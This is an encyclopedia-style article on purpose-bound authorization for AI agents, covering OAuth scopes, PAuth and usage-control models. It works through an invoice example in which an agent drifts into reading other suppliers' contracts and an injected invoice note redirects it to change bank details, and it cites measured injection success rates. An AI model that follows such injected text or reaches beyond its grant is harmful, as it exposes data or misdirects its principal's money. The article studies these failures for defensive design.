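# Continuous purpose-bound authorization for AI agents

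## How agents get permission, and how a task can change during a session

Continuous purpose-bound authorization is a form of access control that checks each action an AI agent attempts, at the moment of the attempt, against the purpose for which someone gave the agent access. In the usual, simpler arrangement, a user consents once at the start, and the agent keeps its permissions until they expire, whatever happens to the task.

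### Agents, tool calls, principals and sessions

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls. A tool call is one request to read data or change something in another system, such as fetching a file or submitting a payment. The model only produces text. A program around it extracts the structured request from that text, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request.

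Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write this loop as a formula. At step *t* the agent draws its next action from

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *f* is the model, *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr* is the trajectory (all earlier actions and their results), and *M* is memory that persists across tasks. Only *p* is sure to come from the user. The trajectory includes every web page, email or invoice the agent has opened, and all of that text affects what the agent does next.

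The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from older work on computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses it for whoever holds an authorization and is accountable for its use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly, counting five layers of principals: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. In this scheme, legitimate authority starts with the human, but the operator's policies can forbid what the human asks for.

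A session is the sequence of messages and tool calls from the first request to the end of the task. A grant is the authority a principal gives an agent, including the limits on that authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or widens the grant. It also distinguishes both from the availability of a tool. An agent may be able to call the payments system without having authority to pay anyone.

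### Least privilege, and a check on every request

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles still shape most thinking about access. Under least privilege, a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Under complete mediation, "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a designer who saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check must update that result whenever authority changes. They also identified a problem that persists. If an owner revokes access to a file while someone is using it, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may badly disrupt their work.

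Least privilege requires someone to know what access a task needs. When an agent starts a task, often nobody knows this yet because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, the plan is usually incomplete when the user delegates the task. The agent finds out which records it needs by looking at other records. Developers are therefore tempted to grant broad access and hope nothing goes wrong.

Systems that check requests usually divide the work between two components. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, calls them the policy decision point, which evaluates the applicable policies to decide whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises how the two communicate. The enforcement point must send a subject (who is asking), an action (such as "can_read") and a resource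 (such as account 123), and may add a context, such as the time of day. The decision point returns true or false. A designer can include a purpose in the context, but the standard does not require one, and a decision point that receives only the three mandatory items cannot distinguish an invoice check from idle browsing.

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place the enforcement point. A check close to the model has rich information about the task, but the agent may find a way around it. Moving the check close to the resource makes it hard to avoid but leaves it with little information about why the request was made.

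### Consent, scope and token

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out an internet standard that lets software act on someone's account without learning their password. The standard defines four roles. Suppose Dana, who works in a company's accounts department, wants an accounts agent to help her. Dana is the resource owner because she can grant access. The agent's software is the client, the company's accounting system is the resource server, and an authorization server issues the credentials.

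1. The client sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The authorization server verifies that she is Dana and asks whether she agrees.
3. If she does, it sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code, which works once and should expire within ten minutes.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and sometimes for a refresh token as well.
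5. The client attaches the access token to each request, and the accounting system validates the token before it serves the request.

A scope is a short string that stands for a range of access. Dana's agent might ask for three: `documents.read`, `suppliers.write` and `payments.create`. She agrees to all three because the agent does many jobs for her department and uses each scope for some of them. The access token in Hardt's example lasts one hour. The client can then use a refresh token to get another access token, with the same or narrower scope, without Dana being present.

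When the accounting system checks the token in step 5, Hardt requires it to confirm that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the requested resource. Neither check depends on what Dana wants at that moment, so the token still works after the task changes. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `files.read` does not encode the task's purpose, the documents that belong to it, or an expiry when the task is done. They use "authorization decay" for authority that was right when someone granted it but no longer is, even though the token has not expired.

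According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), the problem is that a scope covers a type of operation, such as creating payments, while a task implies particular operations, such as paying a specific supplier a specific sum. The server cannot tell which of the actions permitted by the scope belong to the task. Naming the task on the token does not solve this by itself. One of the baseline credentials in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) includes a signature, a subject, a task and an expiry time, but does not restrict actions or resources. A server can therefore confirm which task the token belongs to, but has no record of what that task allows.

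None of this was a serious flaw in the software OAuth was built for. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a user's photos. Its programmers have decided in advance what it does with them, so consenting to the service is roughly consenting to a known behaviour. An agent, however, chooses its calls after the user consents. Agents now use OAuth too. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, builds its authorization on OAuth, and Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in the protocol's public repositories. The Agentic AI Foundation, writing about the protocol's July 2026 revision, acknowledges that OAuth deployments often assume short interactions, while an agent's task may run for a long time and need further privileges. The revision clarifies how a client can request more scopes during a task. The client should keep its earlier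 scopes when it does so, so this step can widen a grant but does not narrow it.

### One invoice, four changes

Dana asks the agent to check one supplier's March invoice, for 4,200 pounds, against the purchase order. Over the next hour four things happen.

The agent notices that a price on the invoice differs from the price on the order. To explain the difference it opens other suppliers' contracts. Nobody told it to. This is **drift**: the agent goes beyond its purpose on its own initiative, with no attacker and no new instruction. Its token covers `documents.read`, so the accounting system hands the contracts over. The agent may well be trying to do a thorough job, and it has still read commercial terms that Dana never asked it to look at. (Researchers have measured how often agents do this sort of thing, with results that depend heavily on the setting.)

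The invoice contains a note telling the agent to change the supplier's bank details. If the agent complies, that is **redirection**, meaning that text from outside has changed what the agent pursues. Security researchers call it prompt injection. The token covers `suppliers.write`, so the request passes again. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks only for a summary of invoices, a message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the final service verifies the caller's credential and executes the payment. They treat it as a case of the "confused deputy", an old name for a program that has authority and uses it on behalf of the wrong party. Such attacks can take very little effort. In all 73 attack runs without a defence in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a two-sentence note on a web page led browser agents to authorise something the task had never named.

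Dana then reads the agent's report, is satisfied, and asks the agent to pay the invoice. This is **revision**, where the principal changes the task during the session. The token covers `payments.create`, so the accounting system accepts the request, which is the correct result this time. It would also have accepted the request twenty minutes earlier, when nobody had asked for a payment.

While the payment is waiting in a queue, Dana cancels. This is an example of **withdrawal**, in which the principal cancels the task or takes back permission. The token may still be valid for another half hour. Revoking it would stop new requests, but as Zhou and Zhang note, revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. The payments system has to cancel the queued payment.

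| Change | Where it comes from | What Dana wants from the agent | Result of the OAuth check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: other suppliers' contracts | The agent | The invoice check, as before | Allowed |
| Redirection: new bank details | A note in the invoice | The invoice check, as before | Allowed |
| Revision: pay the invoice | Dana | The check and the payment | Allowed |
| Withdrawal: cancel the payment | Dana | Nothing further | Token still valid; payment already queued |

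A check can't handle all four changes the same way. In drift and redirection, Dana's purpose stays the same while the agent departs from it, so an accurate record of her first request would be a good standard for judging the agent's actions. After the revision, that record is out of date, and a check based on it would block a payment Dana has just asked for. After the withdrawal, there is no purpose left to compare with, and the system has already allowed the action in question.

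Redirection and revision are also hard for the model to tell apart, because both arrive as text that asks for something new. The difference lies in who wrote it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may inform a decision and a source that has authority to make one. The invoice is good evidence of what the supplier is charging, but it does not authorize a change to the supplier's record, even if the note in it is polite and the new account number is real.

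The changes can also compound. If the agent did alter the bank details, the later payment goes to whoever wrote the note, even though it passes every check at that point, including the check against Dana's own instruction. Siu and colleagues make the general point that a violation at one step corrupts the context the system uses to judge later steps.

### Refinement and drift

An agent can take steps that Dana didn't mention without drifting from the task. To check an invoice, it has to find the purchase order, match the line items and perhaps look up a delivery note. Dana named the invoice and the order and left the rest to the agent. Refinement means turning a task into the steps it already implies. An agent that couldn't do this, or that asked about each step, would be of little or no use.

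Zhou and Zhang distinguish resolving a choice within a grant from expanding the grant. In their example, a user permits an agent to send a report to a partner contact. Looking up the contact in a trusted directory and finding that it is Alice resolves a choice, but copying the report to Bob expands the grant, even if Bob would find it useful. They require a plan π to satisfy A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set available under the grant. If G is everything Dana's token permits, every plan in the invoice example satisfies the condition, including the one that changes the bank details. If G is "records about this supplier and this order, to read only", a plan that fetches the delivery note satisfies it, but one that opens the other suppliers' contracts does not.

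The line is only as clear as the record of what Dana granted, and her request was one sentence long. This supplier's contract and its invoice from last year probably count as refinement. It's unclear whether a price list covering all suppliers would, and Dana herself might not know until someone asked her.

Siu and colleagues ask whether each action serves the user's objective. The other suppliers' contracts arguably pass that test, because they might explain the price difference. But an action can serve a goal without falling within the authority that someone gave for reaching it. Zhou and Zhang make a related point about an existing defence that checks whether a step contributes to the user's task. They note that contributing to the task makes a step relevant but does not by itself authorize it. The contracts are a harder case than the bank details because they are relevant to the task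 but still fall outside the authority given.

### What should a check rest on?

Can a system check each of an agent's actions, as it happens, against the purpose the agent was given, and what should that check be based on? There are five main views.

- **An exact grant.** If the grant names the precise operations that the task implies, as *Beyond OAuth* proposes, the system needs only to compare each request with the grant and never has to judge purpose again.
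- **Ongoing authorization.** Permission is a decision that the system should keep re-evaluating for as long as access is in use, and should be able to reverse partway through.
- **Matching purposes.** The agent's access should carry a declared purpose, and the system should compare it with the purposes that each piece of data is labelled as allowing or forbidding.
- **The plan as a whole.** A single action rarely reveals what it is for, so the system should judge it by its place in the sequence of steps around it.
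- **Limits on effects.** Purpose is too uncertain a thing to enforce, and the system should instead restrict what the agent can change and where data can flow.

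## The view that one exact grant at the start is enough

On the first of the five views, an agent's permissions should be decided when the principal submits the task, because every later check is then a simple comparison with the grant.

The main attraction of fixing the grant at the start is that the agent has read nothing yet except Dana's request. No supplier's note or web page has reached the model, so nobody who writes to the agent later can change a limit that comes from her words alone. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue against fixed policies but concede that once a system updates its policy in response to what the agent observes, untrusted data can shape the policy too. Their example is Progent, a defence in which a second model revises the agent's permissions during the task. They consider it vulnerable because the second model reads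 unfiltered text from outside.

A fixed limit also suits the person who has to review it. Dana is thinking about the invoice when she submits the task, but an hour later she may be in a meeting. She or an auditor can read the limit before the agent acts and compare the agent's log with it afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan.

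Even a crude version of this grant removes a lot of exposure. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small classifier to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task needs. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure of an agent that holds all 15, and adding the classifier raised that to 84.4%. But the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and a general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 11%. Noyan's standard for real use, set in advance, was that fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a permission they need and that precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that the task required) should be at least 0.90. None of the twelve settings Noyan compared for the two models met both conditions.

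These permissions are also still broad, so an agent allowed to make payments for the right task can pay the wrong person. In the *Compromise Is Not Consequence* experiment, a researcher specified by hand which actions and resources were permitted for each task. No harmful request went through after the agent had read the attack, compared with 8.9% to 37.8% under a broad token. Few principals will write such a specification for every task, so this approach requires another way to produce one.

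### Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth already has a way to be more specific than a scope. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in the proposed standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, added a parameter named `authorization_details`, which a client can send wherever it would otherwise send scopes. It holds a list of structured objects. Each has a `type`, and the type determines which other fields the object may contain. For Dana's payment, the object could be:

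```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "4200.00"},
  "creditorName": "Supplier A",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "(Supplier A's account)"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 317"
}
```

The authorization server shows Dana these details when it asks for her consent, and makes the details she approves available to the payments system. The payments system can then refuse a payment of 4,300 pounds, or one to a different account. The authorization server can also fill in details during consent. For example, a client might ask to read some bank accounts and let the user pick which ones.

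The standard leaves the meaning of each type to whoever designs the service, so, as Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge, there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests and tell whether one is broader. The standard also gives clients no way to look up how a type works. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way to do this, along with an error message for requests whose details are insufficient.

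A bigger difficulty for agents is that the values must be known when Dana consents. Suppose she asks the agent to pay the amount on an invoice, provided the invoice matches the purchase order. The amount may not be known yet, and none of the standard's common fields holds a condition that depends on another system's records. A task with several such steps therefore requires several consents.

One way around this is to approve a range. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, has an "open" mandate that records the user's constraints and goals before there is a final shopping cart. In AP2's "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves constraints that a purchase must meet. This is practical for shopping, but a range is not an exact grant. "Up to 5,000 pounds, to an existing supplier" would allow many payments that Dana does not want.

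### How PAuth turns a task into a slice

*Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a system that tries to make the grant exact without requiring the user to know every value in advance. According to the paper, OAuth scopes permit operators, such as `payments.create`, while PAuth permits operations, which are operators together with their operands (the values they act on, such as the amount and the account). PAuth can express an operand as a formula when its value is not yet known.

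Suppose Dana's request is "pay invoice 317 if it matches purchase order 88", and the accounting and payments systems are separate servers. PAuth prepares for the task as follows.

1. Dana signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it. A proxy sends the signed text to both servers, along with descriptions of all the available tools.
2. On each server, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python, with tool calls, assignments, conditions and simple arithmetic. This model has no access to outside data, so a note hidden in an invoice cannot reach it.
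3. Ordinary code checks that the program follows the permitted grammar. If it doesn't, the server tries again up to twice, and if that fails it authorizes nothing.
4. For each of its own tools, the server strips the program down to whatever determines that one call, meaning the source of each operand and the conditions that must hold first. The result is a **slice**.
5. The server compiles the slice into rules that it can check automatically.

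Only step 2 involves a model. The payments system's slice for Dana's task might look like this (the tool names are invented):

```
(* Slice for payments.create *)
let invoice  = accounts.get_invoice("317")
let order    = accounts.get_order("88")
let supplier = accounts.get_supplier(order.supplier_id)
assert invoice.supplier_id == order.supplier_id
assert invoice.lines == order.lines
payments.create(supplier.bank_account, invoice.total)
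```

Each `let` line names a value and its required source, and each `assert` line states a condition. The last line describes the only payment the server will accept for this task without asking Dana. If she had also asked for a summary by email, this slice would be the same, because the payment doesn't depend on the email. The server uses the slice only to check the call it receives. Nobody runs the slice as a program, and the agent can carry out the task in any way.

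This arrangement reduces privacy because both servers receive the full text of the task. That text reveals to the payments system that the payment depends on a purchase order, which an ordinary transfer would not reveal. The PAuth paper treats this as unavoidable, because a server cannot check whether an agent is keeping to a task without access to the task.

### Signed envelopes and the check on each call

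The payments system now has a formula, but the agent will send it a number. The system must check that the number came from the invoice, and it can't rely on the agent for that.

PAuth solves this with **envelopes**. An envelope is a pair ⟨*v*, *e*⟩, where *v* is a value and *e* is the expression that produced it. The server that returns the value signs the pair. When the agent fetches the invoice, the accounting system returns an envelope that contains, in effect, ⟨4200, `accounts.get_invoice("317").total`⟩. The proxy collects the envelopes and attaches them to later calls. It cannot forge an envelope because it holds no server's private key.

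When the agent calls `payments.create`, the payments system verifies the signatures, puts the signed values into the slice and tests the conditions. It then computes the expected account and amount and compares them with those in the call. If everything matches, the payment goes ahead. If the agent sends 4,201 pounds, or has picked up a different account number from a note, the comparison fails and Dana gets a specific question, such as whether she wants to pay 4,201 pounds to that account. PAuth uses the word "block" for this outcome, but the user decides whether the mismatched call goes ahead.

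So PAuth checks every call throughout the task against the purpose it fixed when Dana signed the text, but it never re-evaluates the task itself.

An exact grant works well against drift and redirection. Dana's task doesn't involve changing a supplier's bank details or reading other suppliers' contracts, so either call would prompt a question. But so would fetching the delivery note, an ordinary refinement of the task, unless the server's model had included it in the grant. An exact grant does not allow refinements that were left out of the translation.

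An envelope also shows only where a value came from, not whether it is true. Suppose the server's model had written `invoice.bank_account` instead of `supplier.bank_account` in the last line of the slice. The payment could then go to an account listed on a fraudulent invoice, and the accounting system would still sign the account number correctly. PAuth guarantees that the agent cannot depart from the computation in the slice, but not that the computation is safe. It also relies on servers to keep sessions apart, because otherwise an agent could replay a call authorized in a different session.

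### The AuthBench results

PAuth's designers tested it on AuthBench, which they built from AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They added a shopping suite, bringing the total to 100 tasks, and wrote 634 adversarial calls that changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool the task did not need, or tried to skip a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without prompting the user and blocked every adversarial call.

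The results were the same on two platforms. GPT-4.1 did the translation in the main runs, and three other models also translated correctly on the subsets they were given. Translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and this cost is incurred once per server for each task. Users could save considerable attention, because 26 of the tasks involved at least five tool calls, each of which they would otherwise have had to approve.

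The 634 blocked calls are weaker evidence than they look, because a server that already has the right rules can reject a wrong amount by comparing two numbers. The uncertain step is turning a sentence into the right rules. The evidence for that step is the 100 tasks, whose slices two of the designers inspected by hand. Many of those tasks had been rewritten to make them complete. With AgentDojo's original wording, PAuth accepted 71 of the 100, and the other 29 led to questions for the user. One original task asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in a message from Bob. The rewritten version gives her name, her email address and the two channels.

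The perfect score therefore depends on the task being unambiguous, the server's model translating it correctly, and the user paying attention to the text they sign. PAuth argues that a bad translation will nearly always cause an unnecessary question rather than a breach, because a harmful call would have to match the mistaken rule by coincidence. That is convincing for account numbers and amounts, but less so for a missing condition. If the model left out `assert invoice.lines == order.lines`, the system would pay the right supplier the full total of an invoice that doesn't match the order, with no coincidence needed.

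*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some discouraging evidence about users' attention. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Those who first set rules for four categories, such as spending money, blocked about 40%. They mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions.

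Yan tested standing rules about kinds of action, and a person signing one specific task probably has a clearer idea of what they want. Still, PAuth depends on user review both when the user signs the text and whenever a call doesn't match.

### Tasks that change, and tasks nobody can write out in advance

In the original example, Dana first asked only for a check of the invoice. PAuth would derive no payment from that request, so an early payment would lead to a question, which is the right result. When she later decides to pay, she signs a new task and the servers derive new slices. For a single revision this is cheap, and it leaves a clear record that the authority came from her. (It doesn't settle who else might be entitled to change a task.)

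PAuth would have Dana sign once. It compares a good agent to a secretary who thinks the whole plan through and asks the boss for one approval instead of interrupting at every step. But if Dana had signed "pay invoice 317 if it matches purchase order 88" at the outset, the payment would have been blocked, because one price on the invoice differs from the order. In the example she pays anyway because she has read the agent's report and is satisfied with it, and no server can compute whether she is satisfied.

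Open-ended tasks have this problem at nearly every step. Xiang and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service is crashing and fix it. The agent discovers that the evidence is in a production log, and it can't tell which files to change until it has read the log. They also cite the Slack invitation, which AuthBench rewrote. The narrowest correct grant for that task is very specific, and at the start Bob may be the only person who knows what it is.

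Fixed plans can do badly here, though the measurements are not of PAuth itself. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of what it finds. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. GPT-4o completed 53% of them with no defence and no attack. With CaMeL, a defence that turns the request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything, GPT-4o and the three other models in the main comparison completed none. No attack succeeded against CaMeL. With DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve departures from it, the three commercial models completed between 30% and 37%. *ActGov* (2026) attributes the difficulty to agents often having to take the targets of their actions from outside data while ignoring malicious instructions in the same data.

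PAuth would probably fail differently on tasks like these, by asking the user many questions rather than scoring zero. It asks whenever a call doesn't match, whereas Li and colleagues told their agents to finish every task without asking the user to confirm anything. When someone has to read prose to find a value, as in the Slack task, the server's model cannot express that value as a computation. PAuth then inserts a placeholder that no actual value can match, and asks the user about any call that uses it. Dana's invoice would have the same problem if it were a scanned letter instead of a record with a field for the total.

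The designers reply that the agent should remove the ambiguity before it submits the task. It can look up the missing address, add it to the text and highlight it, and then the user confirms the completed version. They expect developers to build agents that do this because unclear tasks cause interruptions, and they think the gap is small enough for current models to close.

This is a reasonable answer for the Slack invitation, but it moves the risk to the user's review. If an attacker has tampered with Bob's message, the highlighted address will be the attacker's, and the user has to notice. The agent also has to read the message before the final task exists, so an earlier grant must cover the reading.

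The reply doesn't work for debugging, because an agent that fixes failing tests has to change the code and run the tests again to find out what is still broken. It can't learn this by reading beforehand. Under PAuth, that job becomes a series of small tasks, and the developer has to check and sign a new text for each one.

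## The view that permission should be decided throughout use

PAuth fixes Dana's purpose when she signs and compares every later call with what she signed. Usage control, a line of research more than twenty years old, assumes that the facts behind a permission will change during use, so the system has to keep deciding whether the permission still holds. This suits a principal who changes or cancels a task, which is where an exact grant is weakest. It helps much less when the agent strays from the task and the principal's wishes have not changed.

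### Rights that run out

Classic access control uses a table of who may do what to which resource. According to *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004), this approach assumes that a right exists whether or not anyone is using it and allows any number of uses until someone revokes it. An OAuth scope works in much the same way while its token is valid.

Thomas and Sandhu had already dropped this assumption in their 1997 work on task-based authorization. In Park and Sandhu's summary, a right under that scheme is created when a task needs it, can be used once or a fixed number of times, and then disappears. Using one right can also create others, for other people and other records. In Dana's office, checking an invoice could create a right to pay that invoice once. An agent that tried to pay it a second time would fail, even though nobody had revoked the right.

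This works best when somebody has laid out the steps of the job in advance. Accounts departments often do this, but an agent trying to explain a price difference has no such list to follow.

### The parts of the model

Park and Sandhu folded this idea and several others into one general model. It has eight components. Subjects use objects by exercising rights, such as reading or paying. Subjects and objects both have attributes, which are recorded facts such as a role, a price or a remaining balance. The last three components are the tests that decide whether a use may happen:

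- **Authorizations** test the attributes of the subject and the object, together with the right requested. A reader needs enough credit to open an e-book, for example.
- **Obligations** are things that someone must do before or during the use, such as accepting a licence or keeping an advertisement open.
- **Conditions** concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

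A system can apply each test before use starts or while it continues. Mutable attributes, such as a prepaid balance, change as a result of use. Only an administrator can change immutable attributes.

These choices produce the 16 basic models. Each row below is a kind of test, and each column shows when use of the object can update an attribute.

| Test | No update | Before use | During use | After use |
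|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization before use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authorization during use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obligation before use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Obligation during use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition before use | Yes | No | No | No |
| Condition during use | Yes | No | No | No |

Some of the gaps exist because an update during use can't affect the current use if the system decides only beforehand, so the update can wait until the end. For example, a music library that charges a dollar an hour can add up the hours when the track stops. The other gaps exist because conditions, such as the time of day, are outside any subject's control and never update attributes. Real systems usually combine several of the 16.

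### Formal definitions

Park and Sandhu define authorization before use (pre-authorization) as

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

Here *s* is the subject, *o* the object, *r* the right, and ATT stands for the attributes of each. The arrow means that the system allows the use only if the test preA has passed. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, so a designer can add further requirements.

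With a prepaid balance, the test is credit(*s*) ≥ value(*o*, *r*), and an update before use subtracts the value from the credit.

Ongoing authorization has two parts. The first places no requirement on starting:

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ true

The second uses a test called onA, which the system applies while the use continues, and ends the use whenever that test fails:

stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

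Park and Sandhu give the example of a file that ten people can use at once. When an eleventh person arrives, the system lets them in and cuts off whoever started earliest. That earliest user loses access because an attribute of the file has changed, even though they did nothing wrong and no one edited the policy.

These definitions don't describe the order of events. *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, by Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, added that order by rewriting the model in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "once" and "until". Each use has a state, which starts as *initial* and changes as follows.

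| Action | Who acts | Old state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| tryaccess | Subject | initial | requesting |
| permitaccess | System | requesting | accessing |
| denyaccess | System | requesting | denied |
| revokeaccess | System | accessing | revoked |
| endaccess | Subject | accessing | end |

Ongoing authorization then becomes a single rule, where □ means "always" and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the tests:

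□( ¬(*p*₁ ∧ … ∧ *p*ₙ) ∧ state(*s*, *o*, *r*) = accessing → revokeaccess(*s*, *o*, *r*) )

The system revokes a use in progress as soon as any test fails. In one example, Bob has a temporary certificate for a short project, and he loses access while reading if the certificate appears on the revocation list.

The temporal version also specifies when a test "before use" applies, which the older definition leaves unclear. The test could apply when the subject makes the request, when the system grants it, or throughout the time between. Zhang and colleagues chose the first, which is the least restrictive. Pre-authorization alone would therefore let a request through even if the facts changed while it was pending.

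### A rule for Dana's payment

Suppose the company gives Dana's agent two attributes. `purpose` records what Dana has asked for, and only Dana can change it. `budget` is the amount the agent may still spend. Dana sets it, and each payment reduces it. The rules for paying invoice 317 could be:

```
Before use:  agent.purpose = "pay 317"
             and agent.budget >= invoice.total
Update:      agent.budget = agent.budget - invoice.total
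During use:  revoke the payment unless
             agent.purpose = "pay 317" and agent.budget >= 0
```

In the temporal notation, the last rule is

□( ¬(agent.purpose = "pay 317" ∧ agent.budget ≥ 0) ∧ state(agent, 317, pay) = accessing → revokeaccess(agent, 317, pay) )

The third event in the invoice example was the revision, when Dana read the agent's report and asked the agent to pay. The table starts shortly before that, when the agent attempts a payment too soon.

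| Moment | Purpose | Budget | State of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana asks for a check | check 317 | £0 | initial |
| The agent tries to pay | check 317 | £0 | requesting, then denied |
| Dana asks for the payment | pay 317 | £4,200 | initial (new request) |
| The agent tries again | pay 317 | £4,200 | requesting |
| The system subtracts the total | pay 317 | £0 | requesting |
| The system permits the payment | pay 317 | £0 | accessing |
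| The payment completes | pay 317 | £0 | end |

Unlike the OAuth check, these rules block the early attempt. They allow the later one without requiring Dana to sign a new task or get a new token. If the agent tried to pay the same invoice again, the empty budget would stop it.

The budget test differs between the two stages because, if the rule during use still required the budget to cover the invoice, the system would revoke permission for the payment as soon as it subtracted the £4,200. Zhang and colleagues note that an update can make the original test false, so they check it before the update.

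If Dana cancels while the payment is in progress, `purpose` changes, the test fails and the state becomes *revoked*. (Whether the payments system can still hold back the money is a separate problem.)

### Purpose is only another attribute

The core model doesn't treat purpose specially. The rules above only check whether the `purpose` text matches another piece of text, so Dana could replace "pay 317" with "blue" everywhere and the system would make the same decisions.

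Purpose can be assigned to more than one of the components. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (Akaichi and Kirrane, 2022), a survey of the field, treats it as a kind of condition and gives the example of a marketing company that may use data only for scientific purposes. For Dana's agent, an attribute seems the better choice, because the purpose belongs to this agent in this session and other agents in the building will have other purposes. Park and Sandhu accept that the boundary between attributes and conditions is fuzzy. They note that a client's network address could be either, and leave the decision to the system's architect.

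The gap matters more when the purpose doesn't name the action. "Pay 317" fits one payment, but "Check 317" has to cover some of the company's records and not others. The model doesn't determine which records a purpose covers, so somebody has to specify which ones, for instance by labelling records with the purposes they may serve.

Park and Sandhu also leave administration and delegation out of the core model, and for simplicity they treat a subject as an individual human being. So the model doesn't specify who may write to `agent.purpose` or cover an agent that acts for somebody else.

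### Attributes that are out of date or wrong

A decision made continuously can still be wrong if the attributes it relies on are false or out of date. Park and Sandhu acknowledge that attributes must be timely and come from a trusted source, and they leave both requirements to whoever builds the system.

Suppose the decision point works from a copy of `purpose` that it refreshes every five minutes. When Dana asks for the payment, the copy still reads "check 317" until the next refresh, so the system refuses a payment she wants. If she later cancels, the system can still allow the payment until the copy stops reading "pay 317". Checking permission more often between refreshes doesn't help, because every check uses the same old copy.

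An attribute can also be current but still false. The supplier writes the invoice total, for example, so it could be wrong. If the rule tested whether a supplier's record was marked as verified, an agent with `suppliers.write` might be able to change that mark, perhaps following an instruction in an invoice note. Park and Sandhu observe that mutable attributes make this problem worse, because the system must protect the updates as well as the values.

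The temporal rule applies at every moment, but Park and Sandhu expect real systems to check periodically, either at set times or when some event occurs. If the monitor checks every 30 seconds and a payment takes ten, Dana can cancel halfway through and the payment can still finish before the next check. Triggering a check when she cancels removes most of this delay, provided that the cancellation message reaches the monitor, but a change that nobody reports won't trigger a check.

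Simultaneous requests cause a different error. If the agent sends two payment requests at once, both tests may read a budget of £4,200 before either update subtracts anything. Both requests then pass, and the company pays £8,400. Zhang and colleagues assume that updates take effect instantly, and their policies don't cover interactions between simultaneous uses. The usual remedy is a lock that makes one request wait for the other. The formal rule doesn't provide a lock, and agents that run several sub-agents in parallel will often need one.

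### Can anyone tell in advance what the agent could do?

A reviewer can check an exact grant before the agent starts, but usage control makes this advance review harder. Under usage control, a right doesn't exist until someone attempts to use it, and every use can change the attributes that the next decision depends on. To find out what an agent could eventually do, a reviewer has to work through the possible sequences of uses.

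The safety problem is to determine whether a subject, starting from a given state, can ever obtain a particular right over a particular object. *Safety Analysis of Usage Control Authorization Models* (Zhang, Sandhu and Parisi-Presicce, 2006) proves that no algorithm can solve this problem for every usage control system. The proof uses policies to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Objects serve as the cells of the machine's tape, and attributes record what each cell contains, where the machine is reading and what state it is in. The system grants the right exactly when the machine reaches its accepting state, and no algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether that will happen.

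They also found that the problem is solvable if every attribute has a finite number of possible values and no policy creates new objects. The system then has a finite number of states, and a program can search them all. The search time grows as a polynomial in the number of states, but there can be very many states. With three possible purposes and a budget in whole pence from zero to £4,200, the agent alone has 1,260,003 combinations of attributes. Each further record with attributes of its own multiplies that number.

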